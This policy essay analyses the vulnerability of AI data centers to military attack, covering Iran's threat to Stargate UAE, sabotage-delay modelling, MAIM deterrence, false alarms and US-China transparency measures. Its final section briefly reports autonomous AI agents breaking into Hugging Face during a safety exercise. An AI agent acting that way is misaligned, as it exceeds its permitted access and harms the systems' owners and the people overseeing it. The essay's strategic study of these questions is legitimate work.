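Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. On 3 April Iran released a video threatening the campus, in which a military spokesman said that if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, Iran would destroy energy and technology infrastructure in Israel and similar companies in the region with American shareholders. The video then showed the campus.

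Iran did use public imagery in the video, but as a contrast, to claim that it could see what the public couldn't. eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes a Google Maps picture of apparently empty desert, followed by footage of a sprawling campus. Text on the screen read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

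Google may not have hidden anything. Its satellite pictures are often a year or more old, and any taken before construction started in 2025 would show desert. The source of the second set of pictures is unclear. The Next Web calls them night-vision footage, while Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'* calls the night-vision views simulated. The footage is therefore weak evidence that Iran had its own surveillance of the campus.

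The map in the video is better evidence of what Iran knew. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that Iran had the right location, which Reuters described as not publicly known. Iran had therefore found a site whose owners had announced its emirate, size and partners but not its exact location. It may not have needed secret sources, because the planned campus covers 26 square kilometres and free satellite images are sharp enough to show construction on that scale to anyone who searches the desert around the city.

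Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that Iran's threat was more than rhetoric because Iran had already hit commercial data centers. But the threat was conditional, and Iran does not appear to have carried it out. In October, the company building the data center still expected to deliver its first 200 MW by the end of the year.

### Did publicity or distance decide?

Iran's choice of targets suggests that distance mattered much more than publicity. Its drones could cross the Gulf but could not reach Amazon's most valuable and best-documented site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, so Iran hit much less well-known buildings in the Emirates.

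Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was blunter about secrecy. "They're on Google Maps," he told EnterpriseAM, referring to data centers in general. He may be wrong about the picture of one campus in Abu Dhabi, but his point holds for most large sites because their owners can't hide industrial buildings that large for long.

The war also gives little reason to think that obscurity protects a country from an enemy with a longer reach. Analysts told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States had attacked data centers too, and RUSI refers to physical and cyber attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure. The United States presumably did not need a public database to find the data centers.

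The effect of defences is harder to judge. The debris in Dubai came from an interception, so the Emirates were shooting down some of what Iran sent, but they still lost the use of two data centers. Most American and Chinese sites are deep inside very large countries, a protection the Emirates lacked. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College argue in Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* that this location protects the sites from all but the most aggressive attacks.

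War on the Rocks published the opposite view, that distance alone does not reliably protect any data center, citing Ukrainian strikes on Moscow and the Iranian attacks in the Gulf. Those attacks were between neighbours or near neighbours. A Chinese attack on Texas would have to cross the Pacific, and China has no network of allies and bases near the United States like the one America has in East Asia. Intercontinental missiles could travel that far, but both countries normally arm theirs with nuclear warheads, so a government that detected a launch could not safely assume the warhead was conventional.

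Distance matters less for sabotage and cyberattacks. A government can recruit agents in its rival's territory, and a hacker may never need to know which town a computer is in. Knowing which company runs the site and what software it uses is more useful for a cyberattack. Much of the public record, such as land deeds, building permits and satellite images, would be of little help.

The Gulf war is an especially poor guide to retaliation because neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already under attack by the United States and Israel when it struck. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the two leading AI countries could strike each other's data centers but are both nuclear powers. Even if one had a large lead in AI, Wildeford expects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the other could probably protect enough of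 its nuclear forces to strike back. Any large attack on either country's AI data centers would therefore carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that Iran did not face in the Emirates.

### How much delay could an attack buy?

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long the United States or China could delay the other's progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The model is useful here because it puts the number of sites, their concentration and the speed of replacement into one calculation. It has four main steps:

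1. Choose how much "effective" computing a country needs to train an AI of a certain ability. This is the physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as many operations counts the same as twice as many chips.
2. Forecast how each country's computing will grow and how it will be distributed among sites, using Epoch AI's data.
3. Remove a share of it on a chosen date, and perhaps also stop the supply of new chips.
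4. Calculate when the country would reach the target anyway. The difference from the original forecast is the delay.

The results are discouraging for an attacker:

| What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90% of present computing capacity, once | Very little delay |
| The most advanced chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
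| Both | About the same peak delay, but a late attack remains effective for longer |
| Both, and then 90% of all new capacity every month | Much longer delays, at the price of a continuing war |

A country whose computing capacity is growing fast could lose 90% of it and be only slightly behind schedule within a few years. Suppose capacity doubles every year. After the attack the country still has 10% of its capacity, and over the next year it adds as much as it had before the attack. At the end of that year it has 110% of its original capacity and is about ten months behind schedule. By the end of the third year it is only about two months behind, because the chips it lost would by then have been a small part of its total.

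Like the model, this assumes that the country keeps building on schedule. Investors and insurers might not want to back a new gigawatt campus after an enemy has destroyed the last one. The government would then have to pay, or growth would slow and the attack would achieve more.

The Gulf offers some evidence on both sides. AWS has not restored its services after more than seven months, which shows that a damaged site can take a long time to replace, at least in a war zone where the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed supplies. But EnterpriseAM reports that construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the region. Iran did lasting damage to particular sites but seems to have had much less effect on the region's total growth.

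A country that is attacked can also make better use of the computing that survives. In normal times, its computing is divided among many companies and uses. In one scenario in the model, the government takes 90% of what is left, and of everything built afterwards, and gives it to the leading AI developer for research. This nearly cancels the delay from destroying both data centers and chip factories. If the attacker destroys only the factories, the leading developer may end up with more computing than it would have had in peacetime.

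That is probably too optimistic about the defender. The surviving chips would be of several kinds and spread across many places, so they would be poorly suited to one large training run. A developer could still use them for smaller experiments and to run AI research assistants, so they would still help, but perhaps less than the model implies.

In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. Most of the chips a country needs would already be in place by then, and the model assumes that AI would be speeding up its own development. If AI sped up research less than assumed, the same attack could cause a longer delay.

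The attacker would have to destroy several dozen data centers and chip factories to cause a delay of several years. The model's author concludes that a Chinese first strike would be almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more targets than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to fight far from home. Attacking the factories that supply American companies would also cut off many of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy or smuggle.

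The comparison between the two countries is less reliable than the general result. The paper had too little data on Chinese sites to calculate China's share of computing the way it calculated America's. It therefore started with about 14% of the world total, from the two ChinaTalk estimates, and lowered that to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States would restrict chip imports, smuggling and remote access. No database shows how most of that capacity is divided among sites, so an estimate of how many sites an American attacker would have to hit is partly a guess.

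### The sites an attacker has not found

Undiscovered sites matter very differently depending on what the attacker wants:

| Aim | What the attacker has to find | Effect of sites it has missed |
|---|---|---|
| Scare investors, disrupt services or send a warning | One or a few prominent sites | Almost none |
| Stop a particular AI project | The sites the project uses, and any it could move to | Serious if the project can move to them |
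| Keep a country from developing advanced AI | Nearly all its computing, including what it builds later | May defeat the whole purpose |

Iran's attack in March was a limited one. AWS's buildings elsewhere did not make the attack less successful, but they did help AWS's customers, whom the company advised to move their work outside the conflict area.

An attacker who wants to stop one project needs to know which data center is running it, and satellites can't show that. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that a government would attack the wrong data center because it mistakenly believed its rival was training its most advanced AI there. This mistake would be more likely if the rival had started to hide its best work. SpaceX's public statement that Colossus 2 was training Grok-5 would have helped an attacker, but only until the company moved its next training run to another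 site.

Small gaps in an attacker's knowledge can make a big difference when it has to find nearly every site. Suppose a country's leading AI developer uses a quarter of national computing capacity, and an attacker destroys 90% of the capacity it knows about. If the attacker knows about every site, 10% of national capacity survives. If the government then gives nine-tenths of this to the leading developer, the developer has about a third of the computing it had before.

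Now suppose the enemy had failed to find a fifth of the country's capacity. It still destroys 90% of what it knew about, but 28% of the total survives. Nine-tenths of that is 25%, so the enemy has started a war with a major power and left its leading developer with as much computing as it had before the attack.

The enemy also might not realise this. It could photograph the damage at the sites it had hit, but not the sites it had never found. An honest intelligence agency would have to tell its government before the attack that it could not be sure of the result. This uncertainty gives the defender some protection even if the agency has found nearly everything.

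China's unknown capacity would cause this problem for the United States. If China has 3.7 million H100-equivalents, as one of the higher estimates implies, an attacker who wanted to destroy 90% would have to find about 3.3 million. That would mean finding about 48 sites if each were as large as the average of the five known Chinese sites, or about 119 if each were a 50 MW site with chips like VNET's. An American planner without a good list of the smaller sites would not know how many to look for.

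The United States is less transparent than the simple argument suggests, so a Chinese attacker would have the same problem. Public databases give locations for only about half of the computing outside China, most of which is American. China's intelligence services have surely found more, but a list of famous campuses would leave out many smaller American sites. Such a list could be enough for a limited attack but fall far short of what China would need to halt American AI.

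*Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training a model across many locations will eventually let developers build models more capable than today's best without large data centers. If so, an attacker would have to find many more sites. For now, though, developers are building ever larger campuses.

### Why the United States might be more exposed

As far as outsiders can tell, a rival who could hit five sites would do more damage in the United States than in China. The five largest American sites have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of the country's AI computing if Epoch AI's estimates are right. The estimate of the world total is so uncertain that the true share could be anywhere from an eighth to a third. VNET's campus in Ulanqab, the largest known Chinese site by computing capacity, has only about 3% of China's total on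 the same measure.

The consequences might also go beyond AI. Vogt and Kollars warn that much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes how a glitch at an AWS data center in northern Virginia disrupted banking, logistics and government operations in October 2025. The glitch was not an attack, and it affected ordinary cloud services rather than an AI campus, but it shows how widely the effects of a failure in one place can spread.

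Publicity about American data centers is most useful to attackers who have no satellites or intelligence service. Vogt and Kollars expect terrorist groups to see data centers as symbols of the West. Such a group could not search half a continent for a site, but it could find one through news reports. It could not seriously slow American AI, but an attack could harm people at the site and the local community, and perhaps investors' confidence.

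A foreign government could also exploit public controversy without damaging a building. *AI Sovereignty* suggests that a rival could run information campaigns to increase existing resentment of data centers and of the power and water projects that serve them. There is plenty of resentment to exploit in Southaven and in the towns whose officials signed secrecy agreements. The rival would need to know which residents are angry and why, which it could easily learn from American hearings and lawsuits. China has far less public opposition to amplify.

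The United States is also exposed because its companies put computing and chip production within easy reach of hostile states. Stargate UAE is within range of Iranian drones, and the factories that make most of the advanced chips for American data centers are in Taiwan, just off the Chinese coast. In the denial model, an early attack on the world's chip factories causes far more delay than one on data centers, and American companies are the main customers of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Attacking the Taiwanese factories may be the most serious way China could set American AI back, and it would work equally well without any published information about the data centers in Abilene or Memphis.

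Governments can reduce some of these risks by spreading their sites out, as *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* recommends (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026). The Emirates may already be doing so. Sources told Reuters that most of the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, apart from Stargate's first gigawatt, would probably become a network of data centers across the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned and did not confirm the change. Any one strike would do less damage to a network, but a network would be worse for large training runs.

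### Why China might be more exposed

China would find lost chips much harder to replace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has installed about 113,000 chips at its site in Horinger, or about 14% of all the AI chips the company reportedly shipped in 2025. In 64 days, SpaceX brought online 110,000 processors at Colossus 2, each more powerful than Huawei's chips. American companies can buy from several designers, while export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips legally. In the model, fast growth makes an attack on America very ineffective, but growth would be slower in China.

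The United States is also much better able to reach China than China is to reach the United States. It has bases and allies in East Asia, long-range aircraft and decades of experience in fighting far from home. Much of China's new computing is inland, in the north and northwest, where it would be harder to attack but still within reach. Chinese secrecy gives less protection than it might because the government has published the names of the zones where it wants companies to build.

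The United States can also limit China's access to computing without an attack. It could tighten the rules that let Chinese companies rent computing in Malaysia and elsewhere, and it could enforce its ban on chip exports more strictly. China has no equally direct way to cut off American developers from their computing, short of an attack or a blockade of Taiwan. Its control of some rare earth minerals gives it leverage over American supply chains, but American companies could replace those minerals more easily than Chinese companies can replace advanced chips.

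American policy analysts have begun to openly consider intervening to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a scenario exercise on possible American interventions and better ways to track the resources that go into an AGI project. An intervention need not be military, and a recommendation to run an exercise is not a plan to intervene. But the call for better tracking suggests that CNAS considers current American knowledge of China's progress inadequate.

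China's best protection against a large attack is probably its nuclear weapons, followed by any computing capacity the attacker might have missed. Undiscovered sites would not protect the campus in Horinger, but they would make an American president less confident that destroying it and dozens of others would stop Chinese AI. The United States is also protected by nuclear weapons, could lose far more computing before its leading developers ran short, and has an ocean between its main sites and China.

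China therefore looks more exposed to a large military campaign against its data centers, even though less is public about them. The United States looks more exposed to limited attacks, such as sabotage at a well-known campus, a drone strike on an overseas site or a campaign to stir up local opposition. Publicity adds directly to some of these risks, mostly those from people who could not find the sites themselves. Locating sites such as the one in Memphis would be among the smaller problems for a Chinese government that wanted to halt American AI.

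## Does being seen make conflict less likely or more likely?

What a government knows about its rival's data centers can make it more or less likely to attack them. Knowing where a site is makes an attack easier, but if the government also knows what work goes on there, it may decide it has no reason to attack.

### How threats of sabotage could deter

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both kinds of knowledge. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in 2025. Their argument has four steps:

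1. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that no rival could match, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals could not trust a promise that it would never use this power against them, so they would watch its AI projects closely.
3. If a project seemed close to success, they would sabotage it. They might start by secretly degrading its training runs and go as far as destroying data centers.
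4. A country that expects to lose its project this way has less reason to start it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name one activity that would clearly justify sabotage, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without people doing the research. They also stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it must know how far the project has got.

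*Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that someone can monitor the red line. That is a demanding requirement, because satellites cannot show whether people or AI systems are designing the next model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for more transparency partly because a government that could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one would be less likely to destroy a data center that only answers customers' questions. It also calls for countries to build data centers away from cities so that an attack would put fewer civilians at risk, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains.

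China is already following some of this advice by moving data centers inland, though officials say the reason is cheap power and land. But thousands of people may still work at a remote campus during construction. Remote sites could also make war more likely, because a government that expects to kill few people may be willing to attack on weaker evidence. Moving data centers away from cities makes city residents safer, but it contributes to peace only if governments can also judge what the sites are doing.

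### Missed projects and false alarms

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the online magazine Hendrycks edits, objects to this part of his plan. It warns that a government could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. In one example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a superintelligence project, but China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. The example is realistic because China plans to connect its data centers into a national computing network.

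If dangerous projects were rare, many of even a good intelligence agency's alarms would be false. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival has such a project in 5% of years, and that the agency raises the alarm in 90% of those years and in 10% of harmless years. About two thirds of its alarms would be false. If it raised the alarm in only 2% of harmless years, about 70% of its alarms would be correct. A country could therefore make itself safer by letting its rival see that its projects are harmless.

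Z.ai's gigawatt site could easily cause a false alarm. If its chips are like those at Huawei's site in Horinger, an American analyst who assumed they were like those at Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half, and by more if much of the site is still switched off. An analyst could make the opposite mistake at DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab by expecting only routine work for users and missing a later decision to train models there.

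American openness can also cause false alarms. A Chinese analyst could have mistaken Musk's 2 GW announcement for xAI's current capacity, though SpaceX's later filing would have corrected the mistake. Chinese companies publish fewer such documents, so an American analyst who made the same mistake about a Chinese site might not find out.

Computing capacity is also an incomplete measure of progress. AI Frontiers argues that better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less than leading American models cost. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. They could not have learned about DeepSeek's methods from a complete list of Chinese data centers.

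Spies might learn about those methods, but Chinese AI developers are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. AI Frontiers describes American companies' security as lax and predicts that Chinese companies will be harder to penetrate because of their close ties to the government and the state's extensive surveillance powers. Many Chinese developers do publish their models, so Americans can study them, but that reveals little about the next ones.

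A country may benefit when its rival can see it well. If China knows that no American company is close to superintelligence, the United States has less reason to fear a mistaken attack. But a spy who can judge a model's progress may also be able to steal the model. An American company would want to keep that spy out even if the spy's reports would reassure Beijing, and its security measures could make Beijing more suspicious.

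Speed could make all these problems worse. If a breakthrough took only weeks, a government with incomplete information would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking before it was too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give months to years between the start of intelligence recursion and superintelligence. That would leave time to respond if someone noticed that the recursion had started.

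### Would a MAIM policy make mistakes more dangerous?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American think tank RAND, think MAIM would make war more likely. Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other almost obsessively, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

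The RAND researchers also doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to finish first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A threatened country would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would slow its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. They accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Governments would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and MAIM would at least encourage them to discuss red lines, start with mild measures and verify each other's claims.

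They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger, because a frightened government could attack without a theory of deterrence. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage will have prepared for it and may worry about looking weak if it does nothing, so a false alarm would be more likely to end in an attack. Their answer is therefore most convincing if verification comes early, but they expect verification to develop out of deterrence over time.

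They write that if a rival protects its projects and refuses demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". That reasoning would be particularly risky for a country whose sites are hard to see. Chinese companies already have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as American sanctions and competition at home, and American developers also hide who their customers are. A government that treated secrecy as proof of aggression could mistake ordinary business secrecy for hostile intent in either country.

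Mazarr instead proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI and make its data centers harder to destroy by hiding some, spreading them out and defending them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making American AI more resilient.

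Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces a single moment when it must attack or lose. If he is wrong, a promise not to attack may not last. His plan may also undermine itself, because hiding American data centers from a Chinese attack could stop China from seeing that they are harmless. If China hid its own data centers in response, American intelligence would have a harder job.

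In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which governments are unsure of each other's abilities, and thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed is dangerous in itself and encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. Mueller points out that even a mistaken fear of a rival's AI could lead a government to attack. The United States had similar mistaken fears about Soviet weapons in the 1950s.

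### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s the Soviet Union could learn a lot about American forces from newspapers, congressional hearings and published budgets. Americans knew much less about Soviet forces because the Soviet government censored its press and closed large areas to foreigners. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers within a few years, far more than it ended up building, and Congress gave the Air Force more money than President Eisenhower had requested.

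Eisenhower had tried to reduce this kind of uncertainty. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he made a proposal, later known as Open Skies, that the two countries exchange plans of their military installations and let each other take photographs from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as a way to spy on his country. The terms were the same for both countries, but the Soviet Union would have given up much more secrecy and learned less. It would also have revealed that its forces were weaker than Americans feared.

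From 1956, the United States flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union and found few of the expected bombers. But the flights covered only part of the country, and after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, Americans began to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed but could not show the public his best evidence without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

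Spying also caused a crisis. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, and a summit in Paris collapsed as a result. That August the United States recovered its first pictures from a spy satellite. They covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably lower still, and the missile gap was in America's favour.

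Better information ended a costly false alarm, but it did not calm both sides. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was. A year later the Soviet Union was secretly putting missiles in Cuba, and some historians think Khrushchev wanted to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed. A country that seems stronger than it is may become more anxious when its rival learns the truth.

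Satellites did more for stability once both the United States and the Soviet Union had them. By 1972 each government accepted that the other would be watching, and in that year's arms control agreements they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of verification, or deliberately hide weapons from them.

The missile gap suggests that public visibility can matter even when intelligence services know more. American agencies may know a lot about China's data centers, but members of Congress and voters mostly rely on what is public. A president could come under pressure to respond to an imaginary Chinese lead and be unable to publish the evidence against it.

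### Why data centers are harder to judge than missiles

A missile launcher has no civilian use, so analysts who found one knew roughly what it was for, though they could still argue about the missile's range or accuracy. But a data center can train a military system one week and serve ordinary customers the next while looking the same from outside.

A count of data centers is also a weaker measure of a country's strength, because it leaves out the quality of the chips and algorithms. Private companies own most of the largest American sites, so even the American government may not know exactly how each is being used.

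During the later Cold War, each side knew roughly how many missile submarines the other had but could not find them all at once. Knowing the number reduced the fear of a secret lead, and not knowing the locations made a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Large data centers are almost the reverse. A rival government can find the buildings but may not know how much computing they contain or what it is for. An attacker would therefore know where to strike, while neither side would have much reassurance.

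Governments could improve matters by revealing more about their total computing capacity and how they use it, without publishing more exact locations. But verifying how that capacity is used would be much harder than counting submarines. In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated that inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading countries and companies make military AI easier to recognise, for example by using distinct hardware.

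### Four ways to change what each side sees

The two countries could respond to unequal visibility in several ways:

| Policy | Main benefit | Main cost | Who has a reason to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States publishes less | Makes sites harder for terrorists and other small groups to find | Residents, investors and researchers learn less | Developers, some security officials |
| China discloses more | Fewer American false alarms | Exposes Chinese companies to sanctions and may reveal weakness | American officials, Chinese regions that want investment |
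| Both exchange declarations and check them by satellite | Gives the governments shared facts to discuss | Each has to reveal information and trust an incomplete check | Both governments, if they fear a mistaken attack |
| Both rely on their own reconnaissance | Requires no agreement | Neither can easily correct the other's mistakes | Both intelligence services |

American secrecy would do little to stop China from finding the largest sites, and residents would lose information about pollution, water and electricity. China would also lose access to documents such as SpaceX's filing, which can correct exaggerated estimates. State lawmakers are mostly trying to reduce secrecy, so the federal government would have to override local demands for openness.

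Companies could withhold only a site's detailed floor plans and security arrangements and continue to publish its owner, size, emissions and water use. This would do less harm than broader secrecy, because residents rarely need the withheld details to judge a project, and a rival government doesn't need them to judge whether the project is threatening.

More Chinese disclosure would help Americans most because they know less about individual Chinese sites. Beijing could start by disclosing each large site's operator and power capacity, which Chinese officials already have reason to collect. But a Chinese company may worry that the United States would use the information to find smuggled chips or impose sanctions. Beijing may also prefer that Americans overestimate its computing power, as Khrushchev wanted them to overestimate his missiles. The United States could make disclosure less risky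 by promising not to use it for sanctions, although Congress might object and China might not believe the promise.

The United States and China could exchange lists of their AI data centers above 100 MW, with each site's operator, power capacity and expected completion date, so that neither country alone would be asked to reveal more. Satellite images could then show whether the buildings exist and whether their cooling equipment roughly matches the declared power. A government that left a gigawatt campus off its list would find the omission hard to explain.

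A modest lie would be much harder to detect. If a government declared 1,000 MW and commercial images suggested 1,200 MW, the difference would be within Epoch's usual margin of error, so it wouldn't prove the declaration false. The threshold would also leave out smaller sites, which together could hold a lot of computing power.

India and Pakistan have a similar arrangement. In 1988 they signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, even when relations were bad. Each country reportedly left a facility off its first list, so the lists are incomplete evidence of what each side has, but they make clear which facilities the promise covers. American and Chinese lists could support Mazarr's proposed promise in the same way.

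Governments would need access to the sites themselves to learn more than satellites can show. Hendrycks and Khoja mention methods to verify chip locations and AI-assisted inspections, which might let inspectors check a site while learning fewer of its secrets. AI Frontiers objects that AI-assisted verification does not yet exist and may not be ready in time. Declarations could begin without it, but they would not settle whether a site was crossing MAIM's proposed red line.

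If the governments agree on nothing, each will continue to rely on its own reconnaissance. This is the easiest policy to keep, and both countries' reconnaissance is probably good enough that a large campus would not come as a complete surprise. But American intelligence might mistake a cloud computing project for a military one, and China would have no routine way to learn of the mistake and correct it. Each government would also have more reason to spy inside the other's companies, because satellite images cannot establish what a data center's computers are being used for.

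A limited exchange of declarations looks like the best of these policies for preventing war. The largest sites would be difficult to hide, so listing them would give an attacker little new information. The benefit would also be modest, because the most worrying questions are about what happens inside the sites. The exchange might be most useful if it led to regular meetings, where one side could ask about a new campus before its analysts settled on the worst explanation.

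### Has the US–China dialogue dealt with data centers?

The United States and China now have a forum for such questions, but they set it up for other purposes. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would count and what information the countries would share.

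In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models and keeping people in control of them. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that the dialogue also aimed to prevent misunderstandings. Discussing unclear activity at a data center would fit that aim, but none of these accounts mentions the location of data centers, disclosure of their size or a promise not to attack them.

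Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement could help prevent an automatic attack on a data center, though it is unclear whether a cyberattack would count as a major operation. The agreement would not stop a person from ordering an attack based on bad intelligence.

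Three days before the meeting, the American government took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. These steps give Chinese companies another reason to hide which foreign data centers they use. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disagreements over chips and export controls remained.

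Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to agree to notify each other of serious incidents, but not to agree on broad rules for AI. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump, in Shenzhen, opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for closer coordination on safety. Neither position rules out a simple exchange of lists, but inspections would be much harder to agree on.

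The incident channel could still prevent one kind of mistaken retaliation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If American agents broke into a Chinese AI data center, Beijing might mistake the accident for deliberate sabotage. A prompt warning from Washington could help, but Triolo points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents.
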